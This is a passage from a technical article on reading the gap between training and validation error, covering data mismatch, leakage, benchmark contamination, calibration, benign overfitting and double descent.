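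Karpathy's guide recommends first finding a model large enough to overfit, then giving up some training accuracy to improve validation accuracy. If no model can reach a low training error, there may be a bug, which is easier to find before regularisation is added. For the second stage, the guide recommends more real data first, then augmentation, and later smaller models, dropout, weight decay and early stopping. It ends with a larger model, because Karpathy has found a few times that a large model stopped early does much better than a smaller one.

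Enlarging a model without changing its regularisation can raise its test error. He and colleagues trained a 110-layer network with 1.7 million parameters and a 1,202-layer network with 19.4 million. The larger network's training error on CIFAR-10 was below 0.1%, similar to the smaller one's, but its test error was 7.93%, compared with an average of 6.61% for the smaller network. They attributed the difference to overfitting. They had used the same weight decay for both networks and no dropout, and suggested that stronger regularisation might help. The result therefore doesn't contradict Ng's advice, which assumes that the team retunes the regularisation for the larger model. Retuning can also prevent double descent, a pattern in which error rises and then falls again as a model grows.

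## What else can open or hide a gap between the two errors?

A gap between training and validation error can come from variance, which more data and stronger regularisation reduce. It can also appear because the two sets came from different sources, or because the validation set was small and unrepresentative by chance. Other faults hide a real gap. Checking for most of these problems takes much less work than collecting more data.

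### Data from different sources

In Ng's example, a start-up building a cat app has 200,000 pictures from the web and 10,000 that users took with their phones, which tend to be blurrier and badly lit. The app will have to recognise cats in phone pictures, so Ng would put 5,000 of these in the validation and test sets, and train on the other 5,000 plus all the web pictures. Validation error may then exceed training error both because the model hasn't seen those particular pictures before and because it has seen few pictures like them.

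To separate the two, Ng sets aside a random part of the training data as a "training-dev set". The model doesn't train on it, but it has the same mix of web and phone pictures as the training set. If D is the error on this set, the earlier equation gains a term:

V = B + (T − B) + (D − T) + (V − D)

D − T now indicates variance, and V − D is what Ng calls data mismatch. The handbook works through four cases in which the irreducible error is about zero.

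| Training error | Training-dev error | Validation error | Ng's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | High variance |
| 10% | 11% | 12% | High avoidable bias |
| 10% | 11% | 20% | High avoidable bias and data mismatch |
| 1% | 1.5% | 10% | Data mismatch |

The model's error is 10% on the pictures it trained on and 11% on new pictures from the same mix, so collecting more of that mix could lower the 11% by about a point at most. There is no particular reason for the 9-point gap between that and the 20% dev error to shrink. Without the training-dev set, the team would see only the 10% and 20%, which would look like high bias and high variance, and might collect more web pictures.

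Phone pictures may simply be harder, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the model has learned the wrong things. Ng suggests measuring human error on phone pictures, and the model's error on the phone pictures in its training set. The validation pictures can also be easier than the training pictures, which hides variance. If the model's error is 5% on the training pictures, 9% on new pictures from the same source and 5% on the validation pictures, the gap between training and validation error is zero despite 4 points of variance.

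Data from the wrong source can even make predictions worse. Ng gives the example of predicting New York house prices from floor area using additional sales data from Detroit, where houses are much cheaper. Suppose houses of a certain size cost $1,000,000 in New York and $200,000 in Detroit. A model given only floor area and trained on equal numbers of houses from each city would do best to predict $600,000. With nine Detroit houses for every New York one, it would predict $280,000. Adding the city as an input would remove the conflict.

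Web and phone pictures don't conflict in this way, because a cat gets the same label in both. A large enough network can therefore learn from both. Scanned historical documents wouldn't conflict either, but they contain nothing like a cat, so training on them would only waste computation.

To reduce a mismatch, Ng looks through about 100 validation mistakes to see how they differ from the training data. If a speech recogniser fails mostly on clips recorded in cars, the team could record more of them or add car noise to quiet clips. If the team reuses one hour of noise across 1,000 hours of speech, the clips may sound convincing to a person, but the network could overfit to that hour.

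Software can also create a mismatch by accident. Keras, a widely used neural network library, has an option that takes the last part of the data as the validation set without shuffling first. If a file lists all the cats before all the dogs, the validation set may contain only dogs. Shuffling the data beforehand prevents this, although a model that has to predict the future may need a split by date instead.

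### Chance

Two sets from the same source can give different errors by chance. The standard error of a validation error e measured on N examples is √(e(1 − e)/N), which is about 1.2 percentage points for an error of 16% on 1,000 examples. If the training error is 15%, the measured gap is 1 point, but the true gap could easily be between −1 and 3 points. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and a 1-point gap is probably real.

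The mismatch V − D is noisier, because both errors are estimated from samples. With 1,000 examples in each set, the difference between 11% and 12% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so it could easily be chance. The difference between 11% and 20% is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

Ng says that 10,000 examples give a good chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1 percentage points from one model to another. This is true only if the two models, tested on the same examples, make nearly the same mistakes. An improvement of 0.1 points is a net gain of 10 examples. If there are 200 examples that only one of the models gets right, chance alone typically shifts the net result by about √200, or 14 examples, which is more than the improvement itself.

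The formula also assumes that examples are independent. Many language tests ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for these clusters can more than triple the standard error on popular tests. Tripling the standard error is like cutting 1,000 independent questions to about 110.

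The usual error bars can be badly wrong for very small sets, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using them with fewer than a few hundred examples. One test it discusses has 20 questions. A model that answers all 20 correctly has an estimated standard error of zero, yet a model with a true error of 10% would get a perfect score 12% of the time.

### Leakage between the sets

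Leakage means that information about the validation examples has reached the model during training. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) describes it as a leading cause of errors in applied machine learning. The simplest form is duplication. Suppose that a fraction d of the validation examples are also in the training set, and that the model does as well on these as on the rest of its training data. Then

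measured gap = (1 − d) × true gap

Suppose a classifier has a training error of 1% and a true error of 11%. If 30% of the validation pictures are duplicates of training pictures, the measured validation error is 8%, and the gap appears to be 7 points instead of 10.

Near-duplicates, such as two frames from one video or two scans of one patient, can have a similar effect. The effect was large when Beleites and colleagues split batches of cells between the sets. The remedy is to search for copies and near-copies, and to keep everything from one patient, video or batch in the same set.

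An input that reveals the answer can make both errors low and leave no gap between them. If a model predicts pneumonia from hospital records that already list the antibiotics for it, both errors will be low, but the model will fail on patients whom no doctor has diagnosed yet. A search for duplicates won't find this problem, so the team has to check whether each input would be available at the time of the prediction.

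Leakage can also happen before training starts. If a team uses all the data to find the 20 inputs most closely related to the labels before splitting it, the validation labels have already influenced the model. The team can avoid this by splitting the data first and choosing the inputs using only the training set.

### Tuning repeatedly on one validation set

Choosing the best of many models by validation error makes that error too low an estimate of the chosen model's error on new data, as in the earlier example of twenty equally good models. Testing the chosen model on an untouched test set from the same source can reveal this. If the model does much worse there than on the validation set, Ng concludes that the team has overfitted the validation set and needs a larger one.

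Optimism alone doesn't mean that the team chose badly, because the validation set may still have ranked the models correctly. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore measure the harm to the choice itself. Each time a new setting gets the lowest validation error so far, it becomes the leader. Their measure is

relative overtuning = (test error of the final leader − lowest test error of any leader) / (test error of the first setting − lowest test error of any leader)

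Suppose the first setting has a test error of 20%, a later leader reaches 15%, and the final leader has 16%. The relative overtuning is 1/5, because one of the five percentage points gained was later lost. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the first setting tried.

Schneider and colleagues calculated this for tuning runs from seven published studies, leaving out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test result. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and about 10% scored above 1. One study had almost no overtuning, while two others had it in more than half the runs.

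Earlier studies suggest that small datasets are the main danger. One found that validation results were often too optimistic on datasets of 1,000 examples or fewer. Another found little overfitting in Kaggle's machine learning competitions, despite heavy reuse of the same test data.

### Contaminated benchmarks

Developers usually compare language models on public benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. The text that the models train on may include those questions. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this contamination: exact copies of the questions, reworded versions, and other questions from the same source. The third level is like training on an ordinary training set, so it is misleading only if people take the score as a measure of more general ability.

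In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch. They deliberately added as many as 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, to the training data. With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved hardly any more problems than clean models, which saw no copies. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to nearly zero, the same as for clean models.

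A hundred copies made up a large share of the training text, about 2% for the largest model and 20% for the smallest. But the log loss on the test solutions was far more sensitive than the score. A single copy lowered the loss of nearly every model below that estimated for a model trained on unlimited clean text. That estimate is an extrapolation from small models, with one training run per setting, but a held-out loss below the estimated minimum is a good reason to look for leaks.

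But rewording the questions is not a complete check. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) invented 2,048 programming tasks, each with four plausible answers and a private fact needed to identify the right one. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), each on the facts for a different half of the tasks. Each task could then serve as its own control, because only one of the two adapters had seen its fact.

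Without the fact, accuracy was about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Seeing the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points across two models and two languages. The gain was nearly the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after changes to the names and structure of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues' small models seem to have memorised text, which a few changed words can disrupt, whereas Singh's had learned facts that they could use in other wordings. A large drop in accuracy after rewording therefore suggests contamination if the new questions are no harder, but a contaminated model may not show a drop.

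A more direct check is whether a model can recite the test. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four public base models (models not further trained as assistants) some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. They counted a different test question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer word for word. The table gives the results for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and the average scores on 20 benchmarks.

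| Model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base falls from first place to last. The correction in the final column is harsh, though, because a model could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100 to 3.66, which is surely too low. The recitations are strong evidence that the test data leaked, but we can't tell from them what the model would have scored without the leak. A model that recites nothing may also have been trained on test data.

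Developers who have the training data can search it for benchmark text. *HRM-Text* (2026) looked for sequences of tokens (words or word fragments) shared by the benchmarks and the training text, and compared scores on questions with more and less overlap. For its 1-billion-parameter model, overlap had a significant effect on one benchmark, DROP, when the search used 13-token matches, but not when it used 20-token matches. The model still scored 81.1 on the 5,904 DROP questions with no overlap. This kind of search can miss paraphrases and translations.

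### How software records training error

The recorded training error sometimes differs from the finished model's error on the training set, which distorts the gap. Dropout and augmentation make the training examples harder to get right, which raises the recorded training error. Neither applies during validation, so the gap looks too small. A weight penalty has the same effect if the software adds it to the training loss but not to the validation loss.

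The gap also depends on when each error is measured. Keras reports training loss as an average over the epoch, as the model improves, but calculates validation loss with the model at the end. If training error falls steadily from 30% to 10% during an epoch and validation error at the end is 12%, the recorded training error is 20%. The gap appears to be −8 points, but it is 2 points when both errors are measured at the end.

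The example log in CoCalc's *training with built in methods* shows a training accuracy of 83.7% and a validation accuracy of 94.2% after the first epoch. The most likely explanation is that the training figure includes the first few batches, when the model had learned almost nothing. *Training Loss > Validation Loss?* suggests moving the training curve half an epoch to the left. This correction is reasonable when the loss is changing steadily, but not in the first epoch, when most of the improvement may come early.

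It is safer to measure training error by running the finished model over the original training examples with dropout, augmentation and penalties switched off. This takes one extra pass through the data, or less with a random sample.

### When loss and accuracy disagree

Log loss and error rate can support opposite diagnoses even when both are measured correctly. Many classifiers train on log loss, which is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. The error rate depends only on which answer the model ranked first, but log loss also depends on the model's confidence. In a two-class problem, a wrong answer given with 80% confidence has a log loss of −log(0.2), or 1.6, while one given with 99% confidence has a log loss of −log(0.01), or 4.6.

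Suppose a model is equally confident in all its answers on a validation set, and training continues from an early checkpoint to a later one.

| Checkpoint | Confidence | Validation error | Validation log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Later | 99% | 15% | 0.70 |
| Later, with confidence reduced | 85% | 15% | 0.42 |

The later model makes fewer mistakes but has a higher loss, and nearly all of that loss comes from the 15% of answers that are confidently wrong. Someone watching the loss would say that the model had begun to overfit and would stop training, while someone watching the error rate would continue.

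*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. Late in training, the network's test loss rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling its weights leaves all its answers the same but raises its confidence in them, which lowers the training loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear classifier can fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent increases the weights without limit. Meanwhile, the boundary between the classes slowly approaches the one with the widest margin on either side, which can improve accuracy on new examples. They point out that further training can therefore help even if the validation loss rises.

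Language models trained repeatedly on the same text can show a similar pattern. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a conventional 1-billion-parameter model for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. After its validation loss began to rise, the model kept improving on multiple-choice benchmarks. Its loss on the right options rose, but its loss on the wrong options rose faster, so it got better at telling them apart.

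A team can test whether overconfidence explains a rising loss by rescaling the model's confidence before comparing checkpoints. The usual method, temperature scaling, multiplies all the log-probabilities by one number and then adjusts the probabilities to add up to 1. The number is chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. Temperature scaling doesn't change which answer is most probable. In the table, it lowers the later model's loss from 0.70 to 0.42, below the early model's 0.50.

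In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the loss into calibration error, which the best possible rescaling of the predicted probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. They found that the two are usually lowest at different times in training, so stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise between them. On a range of tasks, they got a lower test loss by stopping when the validation loss after temperature scaling was lowest and keeping the rescaled probabilities.

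Overconfidence still matters if someone relies on the probabilities, such as a doctor who orders a scan whenever the predicted risk is above 5%. But if the loss no longer rises after rescaling, the team can correct the probabilities without shrinking the model or collecting more data.

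## Does the gap measure variance, and does training error measure bias?

Ng's diagnosis uses the training error minus the irreducible error to measure bias, and the gap between training and validation error to measure variance. We can check this exactly for least squares. The table uses the earlier example with 20 features, where the irreducible error is 1 and the squared bias is 0.5.

| Training examples | Training error minus irreducible error | Squared bias | Gap | Variance |
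|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 1.63 | 1.03 |
| 200 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 0.485 | 0.500 | 0.030 | 0.015 |

With 50 examples, the training error of 0.90 is below the irreducible error of 1.0, so the diagnosis shows no avoidable bias, even though bias makes up a third of the reducible error. With unlimited data, this model would have an error of 1.5. Fitting it to only 50 examples lowers the training error by 0.60 from that level, and the diagnosis counts the 0.60 as variance. The total reducible error is still right, because the diagnosed bias and variance (−0.10 and 1.63) and the actual ones (0.50 and 1.03) both add up to 1.53.

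With 2,000 examples, the estimate of bias is nearly right, but the gap is about twice the variance, because training error is now about as far below 1.5 as validation error is above it. The mistake hardly matters, because the gap and the variance are both tiny.

Subtracting the training error from both sides of the squared-error decomposition gives a general rule:

gap = variance + (irreducible error + squared bias − training error)

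The gap equals the variance only if the part in brackets is zero, and nothing about fitting a model makes it zero.

### When training error is zero

A model interpolates its training data when it fits the data exactly. Its training error is then zero, so the gap equals the whole validation error, including the noise and the bias. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks to this point on the CIFAR-10 photographs. These included Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks that apply the same small filters all over a picture, and a fully connected network, which has no such structure.

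| Network | Regularisation | Labels | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | Random cropping, weight decay | True | 0% | 10.95% |
| Small Inception | None | True | 0% | 14.25% |
| Small AlexNet | None | True | 0% | 23.93% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | None | True | 0% | 47.61% |
| Small Inception | None | Random | 0% | 90.22% |

Ng would diagnose high variance in every row. But the second and fourth networks both have about 1.7 million parameters and no regularisation, and their test errors differ by 33 points. Adding weight decay to either lowered its error by less than 1 point. The choice of architecture mattered far more, which the training errors do not show.

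For the last row, Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a random class, and the network memorised all of them with no change to the training settings. If the labels of new pictures are random too, no predictor can get below 90% error, so the 90-point gap is all irreducible error and more data would not help. A larger Inception network memorised about 95% of more than a million random ImageNet labels.

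### Bias in nearest-neighbour models

Nearest-neighbour models are simple enough to show where an interpolating model's error comes from. The prediction at an input x is the average outcome of the k closest training examples. With k = 1, the model copies the closest example, so its training error is zero. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, treats the training inputs as fixed, so that only the noise in the outcomes is random. If the noise has variance σ²,

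bias at x = f(x) − the average of f over the k nearest training inputs

variance at x = σ²/k

At a training input, the closest training example is the input itself, so the one-neighbour model has no bias there. In the textbook trade-off, raising k lowers the variance but usually raises the bias, because it brings in examples with different true values.

A new input usually has no exact match in the training set. Suppose f(x) = x², so the true value at x = 10 is 100, and the closest training inputs are 11 and 8. On average, the one-neighbour model predicts 121, which is 21 too high. The two-neighbour model predicts the average of 121 and 64, which is 92.5, or 7.5 too low. Using two neighbours therefore reduces the bias and halves the variance.

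Curth tested this in a simulation with 100 training examples, five inputs, a curved true function and noise with σ = 5. At the training inputs, bias fell steadily to zero as k fell to 1. At 100 new inputs, the one-neighbour model had considerable bias, and an intermediate k gave the lowest. Between k = 1 and k = 10, models with lower variance also had lower bias, so there was no trade-off.

The one-neighbour model's expected error on new inputs is the sum of 25 from noise, 25 from variance, and the squared bias. Its training error is zero, so its gap is more than twice its variance. Curth also ran the simulation without noise, and the variance was zero and the whole error was bias. Someone using the gap to measure variance would attribute all of that error to variance.

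How much of this error counts as bias depends on what one averages over. In the earlier definition, the inputs also vary between training sets. The closest example may be at 11 in one training set and at 9 in another, so the errors partly cancel in the average prediction, and the part that cancels counts as variance. The total error is the same under either definition, and more data reduces it by bringing the neighbours closer.

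### Memorising noise without much harm

An interpolating model also memorises the noise in its training labels, but this can have little effect on its other predictions. Suppose the labels of 100 training examples are pure noise with variance 1, and the model has m independent, normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best possible prediction is always zero, with an error of 1. If m is at least 100, some set of weights fits the labels exactly. If m is more than 100, many sets do, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

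To reproduce a label of 1 on one example, the model can give each feature a weight equal to its value in that example divided by m, the number of features. The features' contributions then add up to about 1 on that example. On a new example, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the total is typically 1/√m. With 10,000 features, that is 0.01, so 100 memorised labels add a variance of only about 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. The exact variance is 100/(m − 101).

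| Features | Training error | Validation error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

With 10,000 features, the gap is about a hundred times the variance. Almost all of it is irreducible error.

There is no pattern to learn in this example. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a linear model can learn a real pattern, memorise the noise and still predict almost as well as possible. The inputs must vary a lot in a few directions, which the model can use for the pattern, and a little in a great many others, where it can hide the noise. The number of these minor directions must be much larger than the number of training examples. Up to a constant factor, the error added by noise is then

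σ² × (k/n + n/R)

where k is the number of major directions and R is the effective number of minor ones. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k weights from n examples. The second is the cost of hiding the noise, as in the table.

These conditions don't necessarily apply to other models. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that even for linear models, they can depend on whether the data are normally distributed and on how one measures the size of the weights.

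Curth prefers to call this "benign interpolation", because "overfitting" already implies harm. The interpolation stops being benign when the model is tested on its training inputs with fresh labels. An interpolating model predicts the old label, including its noise, so its expected error there is always 2σ², twice the irreducible error. Inputs could repeat like this if a survey records only broad categories, so that different people have the same inputs.

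### Does this need a new theory?

Zhang and colleagues argued that standard explanations for why models do well on new data could not account for their results. Many of those explanations rely on a model being unable to fit random labels, and these networks could. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that other theories, some of them decades old, already cover such cases. One is a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

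true error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here P is a weight assigned to the fitted model before anyone sees the data, and the weights of all possible models add up to at most 1. There can be infinitely many models, as long as some get more weight than others. One option is to give more weight to models that compress to smaller files, so that log(1/P) is about 0.69 × C for a file of C bits.

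With 50,000 training pictures and a δ of 5%, a classifier that compresses to 8,000 bits has a true error at most about 24 percentage points above its training error. Memorising 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which pushes the bound above 100%. The bound therefore distinguishes between two models that both have zero training error. Wilson cites a version that guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

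Wilson also reproduces the behaviour with a degree-150 polynomial whose coefficients are penalised more for higher powers of x. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve, but can still fit pure noise exactly.

This is a good answer to the claim that the results defy existing theory, but it doesn't justify the diagnosis. The bound limits the size of the gap without dividing it into bias and variance, and it requires the model's compressed size, which nobody can work out from the two errors. Wilson also considers it an open question why larger networks tend to compress better.

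### Measurements in neural networks

Geman and colleagues claimed in 1992 that in neural networks, "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units". Neal, Mittal and colleagues knew of no published measurements of both quantities in neural networks since then, so they measured both in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018). They used networks with one hidden layer and no weight decay, dropout or augmentation. For each width, they trained 50 networks on 50 resampled versions of the training set, generally continuing long after the networks had fitted every training example.

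Neal and colleagues found that bias and variance both fell as their networks got wider, whether they trained on three sets of images, a set of only 100 handwritten digits, or 80 noisy points on a wave. But with the 100 digits, bias fell steadily only when they tuned the step size separately for each width.

They also trained 100 networks at each width, combining different training sets with different random starting weights, to split the variance into two parts. The part due to the training set rose slowly with width and then levelled off. The part due to the starting weights fell, which lowered the total.

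Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured the bias and variance of ResNet-34, a convolutional network with skip connections, at widths from 2 to 64 filters in its first group of layers. They randomly split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half three times and trained one network on each half, for six networks per width. The bias fell steadily with width, while the variance rose and then fell. Checking the method on two separate parts of the data changed the bias by 0.6% and the variance by 3%.

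The two studies are compatible. Yang and colleagues point out that variance also rises among the narrowest networks in some of Neal and colleagues' graphs. The 1992 claim therefore seems to hold for narrow networks but not for wide ones.

The result also depends on whether the network grows wider or deeper. When Yang and colleagues added layers, the bias fell and the variance rose slightly.

In the main ResNet-34 experiment, the variance was small compared with the bias. Wide networks like these can usually fit all their training images, so a model with almost no training error may still have test error that is mostly bias. Both studies measured bias against the actual labels, so their bias includes any label noise, but CIFAR-10 has little of it.

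### Bias is not approximation error

Training error and the gap may be better guides to approximation and estimation error, which compare models within a class, than to bias and variance. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the class contains only two models, one that always predicts +1 and one that always predicts −1. The best possible prediction is zero, which has a squared error of 1. Both models have a squared error of 2, so the approximation error is 1 and the estimation error is zero.

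Fitting selects whichever label is more common in the training set, so half of all training sets lead to +1 and half to −1 (ignoring ties). The average prediction is zero, which is the best possible, so the bias is zero and the variance is 1. With 1,001 examples, the expected training error is about 1.95 and the gap is about 0.05. Treating training error as bias and the gap as variance would therefore suggest almost pure bias, when the reducible error is all variance. More data would not shrink this variance, because the two models are equally good and each would still be chosen half the time.

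But the diagnosis still leads to the right remedy, which is to enlarge the class so that it includes a prediction of zero.

Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, worked out how the two decompositions are related. For squared error and a family of similar losses,

bias = approximation error + estimation bias

variance = optimisation error + estimation variance

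For squared error, "bias" here means squared bias. Estimation bias is the error of the average prediction minus the error of the best model in the class. Estimation variance is the average error of the exact fits minus the error of the average prediction. In the coin-toss example, the estimation bias is −1, which cancels the approximation error of 1.

Estimation bias can be negative because an average of models may not belong to the model class. Brown and Ali give the example of regression stumps, which predict one value below a threshold and another above it. The average of two stumps with different thresholds has two steps, and may fit better than any single stump. In their experiments with regression trees on artificial data, the bias was zero beyond a depth of 6, but the approximation error was not.

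In ordinary least squares, the average of the fitted models is the best model in the class, so the estimation bias is zero. The squared bias of 0.5 in the earlier example is therefore also the approximation error.

### Why classification error is different

How variance affects the share of wrong answers depends on whether the classifier's usual answer is right. Suppose two pictures both show cats, and a classifier's answer to each depends on its training set.

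| | Says "cat" | Most common answer | Error of most common answer | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 60% of training sets | Cat | 0% | 40% |
| Second picture | 40% of training sets | Not a cat | 100% | 60% |

The answers vary equally for both pictures, but this variability adds 40 points of error for the first, because the classifier sometimes gives a wrong answer, and removes 40 points for the second. A single measure of variability therefore can't simply be added to the bias.

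Brown and Ali adapt an earlier proposal that measures the effects instead. The bias-effect is the error of the most common answer minus the irreducible error, and the variance-effect is the average error minus the error of the most common answer. The irreducible error and these two effects always add up to the average error, but the variance-effect can be negative, as it is for the second picture.

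Log loss does split into a plain sum of bias and variance, provided the average prediction is the geometric mean of the models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) uses this sum to measure bias and variance. Suppose two training sets lead to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for the right class out of two. The geometric means for the right and wrong classes are 0.67 and 0.22, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. The loss of this average prediction is −log(0.75), or 0.29, and the average loss of the two models is 0.40. If these were the only possible training sets, the bias would be 0.29 (including any noise in the label) and the variance would be the remaining 0.11.

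### Measuring variance directly

The most direct way to measure variance is to train the same kind of model on separate training sets and compare the predictions. Yang and colleagues' method needs only two. If the models predict p₁ and p₂ for the same input, an unbiased estimate of the variance there is

(p₁ − p₂)² / 2

One input gives a very rough estimate of the variance, but averaging over thousands of validation inputs makes it much more precise. Subtracting this average from the models' average validation error gives an estimate of squared bias plus noise. For example, if the validation error is 0.30 and the variance is 0.05, the other 0.25 would remain after averaging the predictions of infinitely many models trained on separate training sets of the same size.

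The main drawback is that each model trains on only half the data. In the least-squares problem with 100 examples, this method would give a variance of 1.03, which is correct for 50 examples, but the variance for all 100 is 0.38. Resampling the training set with replacement, as Neal and colleagues did, keeps its size the same, but each resampled set contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

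A cheaper method is to train several models on the same data with different random starts. For any group of models,

average squared error of the models = squared error of their average prediction + average squared distance from that prediction

If the true value is 10 and two models predict 7 and 9, their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. Their average prediction of 8 has a squared error of 4, and each model's prediction is a squared distance of 1 from that average. This spread of 1 equals the improvement from averaging the models, from 5 to 4, and a team can measure it without labels.

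But the spread between random starts misses the part of the variance that comes from the training set. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) notes that a group of models trained from different starts captures at most the full variance, and that the models can share a bias without disagreeing. In the least-squares case with 50 examples, an exact search gives the same weights from every start, so the spread would be zero even though the variance is 1.03.

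Some work on language models uses "variance" to mean inconsistency between one trained model's answers to the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally collected at least 30 answers to each question and measured how much of the model's error came from this inconsistency. They found that this share rose with the length of the model's reasoning. This kind of variance doesn't measure how much the model would change with a different training set, so a team can't use it to decide whether to collect more data.

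## Can more data raise the error, or lower the bias?

For a fixed linear model with more examples than features, adding data reduces the variance and does not change the bias. In other settings, adding data can raise the error on new examples, and with some methods it mainly reduces the bias.

### A peak in the learning curve

The earlier least-squares formulas required at least two more examples than features. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) studies what happens with fewer. Suppose there are p = 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, each with variance 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the squares of the true weights sum to 1. With fewer than 1,000 examples, gradient descent starting from zero again finds the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. With more than 1,000 examples, it finds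 the ordinary least-squares fit.

The excess error is the validation error minus the noise variance of 0.01. With n examples it is approximately

(1 − n/p) + 0.01 × n/(p − n) when n is below p

0.01 × p/(n − p) when n is above p

| Training examples | Training error | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
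| 990 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

(The exact formulas subtract 1 more in the denominators. This matters only near the peak, where it gives 1.11 at 990 examples and an infinite expected error from 999 to 1,001.)

A team with 900 examples would see a training error of zero and a validation error of 0.20. It would correctly diagnose high variance and collect more data. Ninety more examples would make the excess error five times as large, and the excess error wouldn't fall below 0.19 again until the team had about 1,053 examples.

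The term 1 − n/p comes from directions that the training inputs don't cover. The inputs of n examples span only n of the 1,000 directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets the weights to zero in all the others. With 500 examples, it misses half of the squared length of the true weights on average. Half of that loss is squared bias, because the average prediction is too close to zero, and the rest is variance, because each training set covers different directions. Noise adds only 0.01, so about half of the excess error at 500 examples is squared bias, even though a training error of zero suggests there is none.

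Noise causes the peak. In a smaller problem with two features, the true weights are 1 and 0. The first training example has inputs (1, 0) and the label 1, and the minimum-norm fit to this example alone recovers the true weights. A second example has inputs (1, 0.1) and the label 1.1, which includes 0.1 of noise. The only weights that fit both examples are 1 and 1. The two inputs differ by just 0.1 in the second feature, so the model needs a weight of 1 on that feature to account for the 0.1 difference between the labels.

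A data matrix is ill-conditioned when some combination of its rows nearly cancels out, as the difference between these two does. In the larger problem, we can measure this by multiplying each training input by a coefficient, with the squares of the coefficients adding up to 1, and summing the results. The shortest vector we can make this way has a length of about 9 with 500 examples, but only about 0.2 with 990. With 990 examples, fitting noise of 0.1 in that combination therefore shifts the weights by about 0.5. The model can fit the noise with small weights when there are well below 1,000 examples, because it has many more weights than it needs to fit them. Well above 1,000, it can't fit the noise exactly and averages much of it away.

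When error falls, rises and falls again as data are added, the pattern is called double descent by sample size, or peaking, its older name. In *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, Loog and Viering (2022) trace the first observation to 1989, in a linear classifier. Double descent by model size is the same pattern when the training set stays fixed and the model grows. In both cases, the error peaks where the model can only just fit its training data.

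### Double descent in neural networks

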